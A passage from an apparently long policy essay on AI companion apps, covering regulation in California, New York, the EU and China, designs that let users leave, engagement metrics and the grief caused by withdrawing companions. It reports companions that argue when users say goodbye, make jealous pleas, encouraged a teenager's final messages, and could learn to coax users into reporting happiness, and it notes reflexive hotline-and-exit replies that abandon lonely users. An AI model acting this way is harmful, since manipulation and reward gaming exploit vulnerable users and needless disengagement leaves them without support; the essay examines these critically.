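Disclosure is the most common duty, although most companion users already know that they are talking to an AI. The three-hour reminders would also miss most of the use that researchers have studied, because they depend on the length of a single session. Someone could return for shorter sessions every evening for a year without seeing one. Judy's two hours a night with her fraudster would not have triggered a reminder, and neither would the much shorter daily use in the ChatGPT trial.

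An early version of SB 243 would have addressed engagement optimisation more directly, by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The final law lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

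The EU's ban on manipulation covers techniques that have the objective *or the effect* of seriously distorting people's decisions and causing significant harm. Under an explanatory note to the law, the company need not have intended the harm. But the ban also refers to "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques, so a company could argue that a plea its AI learned to make in training was not purposeful.

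China's draft deals most directly with the behaviour that romance fraud and companion products share. Its rule on users leaving would apply to a companion that argues when someone says goodbye, whether or not anyone designed it to. The ban on making dependency a design goal is easier to avoid, because a company can say its goal was retention.

### Designing a companion that lets people leave

The simplest remedy is to let users leave without trying to persuade them to stay. When a user said goodbye, the companion would reply briefly, ask no questions and send no messages until the user returned. Users could delete their accounts without a farewell conversation. The farewell audit found no manipulative replies from the well-being app Flourish, so such a design is feasible.

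A company should make one exception, for users who may be about to harm themselves. They need a response that interrupts the story and directs them to human help. In Garcia's account, Sewell's last messages to the chatbot were about "coming home" to it, and it encouraged him to come. Companies would have to test this response carefully, because if a companion treated every sad goodbye as an emergency, the interruptions would become another way to keep people talking.

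Reducing warmth is a less certain remedy. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth in the British trials, so a cap would have to be below that level to reduce attachment. Users found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, which suggests that a general assistant could be cooler without being less useful. But warmth is much of what people pay for in a companion. A company could instead keep the affection and remove jealousy, appeals for care and claims to suffer when the user is away.

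The most important change would be to the measures a company uses to choose between versions of its product. Suppose 70% of users return to version A after a month, and 12% say they have tried and failed to use it less. For version B, the figures are 66% and 5%. A company that measures only return visits will choose A, but it would have a reason to choose B if it also asked users about loss of control, regret and neglected friends.

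Such tests need not be large. A company would need about 1,700 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 0.05 significance level, a difference like the one between warm and cold AI in the British trials (25% against 21%). A company with millions of users could recruit that many in a day, but it would have to follow them for at least a month.

Surveys also have weaknesses. Harvey felt that his fraudulent relationship had done him good, and an attached user may defend a companion in the same way. If a company trained on the answers, its companion could also learn to coax users into saying they are happy. Using the survey to reject harmful versions, but not as part of the reward signal, would be safer. Researchers could also offer to pay some users to stop using the companion for a week, then ask how they had felt and whether they wanted to return.

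### Choice, lost benefits and grief

Adults may reasonably object that their relationships are their own business. People are free to spend their evenings on television or a difficult boyfriend, and a woman who enjoys a jealous AI character shouldn't need a regulator's permission. This is a good argument against banning companions or making them all cold, but a poor one against easy exits, which leave every option open. The same respect for choice applies to Carlos's request that Ani stop.

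Some protections would make AI companions less helpful to users. These companions can relieve loneliness for a while, and a few Replika users credit the app with preventing their suicide. A company worried about lawsuits might respond to any mention of despair by giving a hotline number and ending the conversation. This would protect the company but leave a lonely person with nobody to talk to. Regulators should therefore count the people who lose support because of a safeguard as well as those it protects.

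Withdrawing a companion can itself do harm. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared, reminded them that they could export their data, and directed anyone who needed support to a list of resources. The planned sale would spare adults that loss. Excluding children's accounts from the sale protects their privacy, but any child still attached to a character will lose that character.

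A regulator that orders a sudden change could cause the same grief that Replika caused when it restricted erotic role-play in 2023. If nobody is in immediate danger, a company could give several weeks' notice, let users save their conversations, and reduce the harmful behaviour before removing a character. If a companion is encouraging someone to hurt themselves, the company should stop it at once and offer the user human support.
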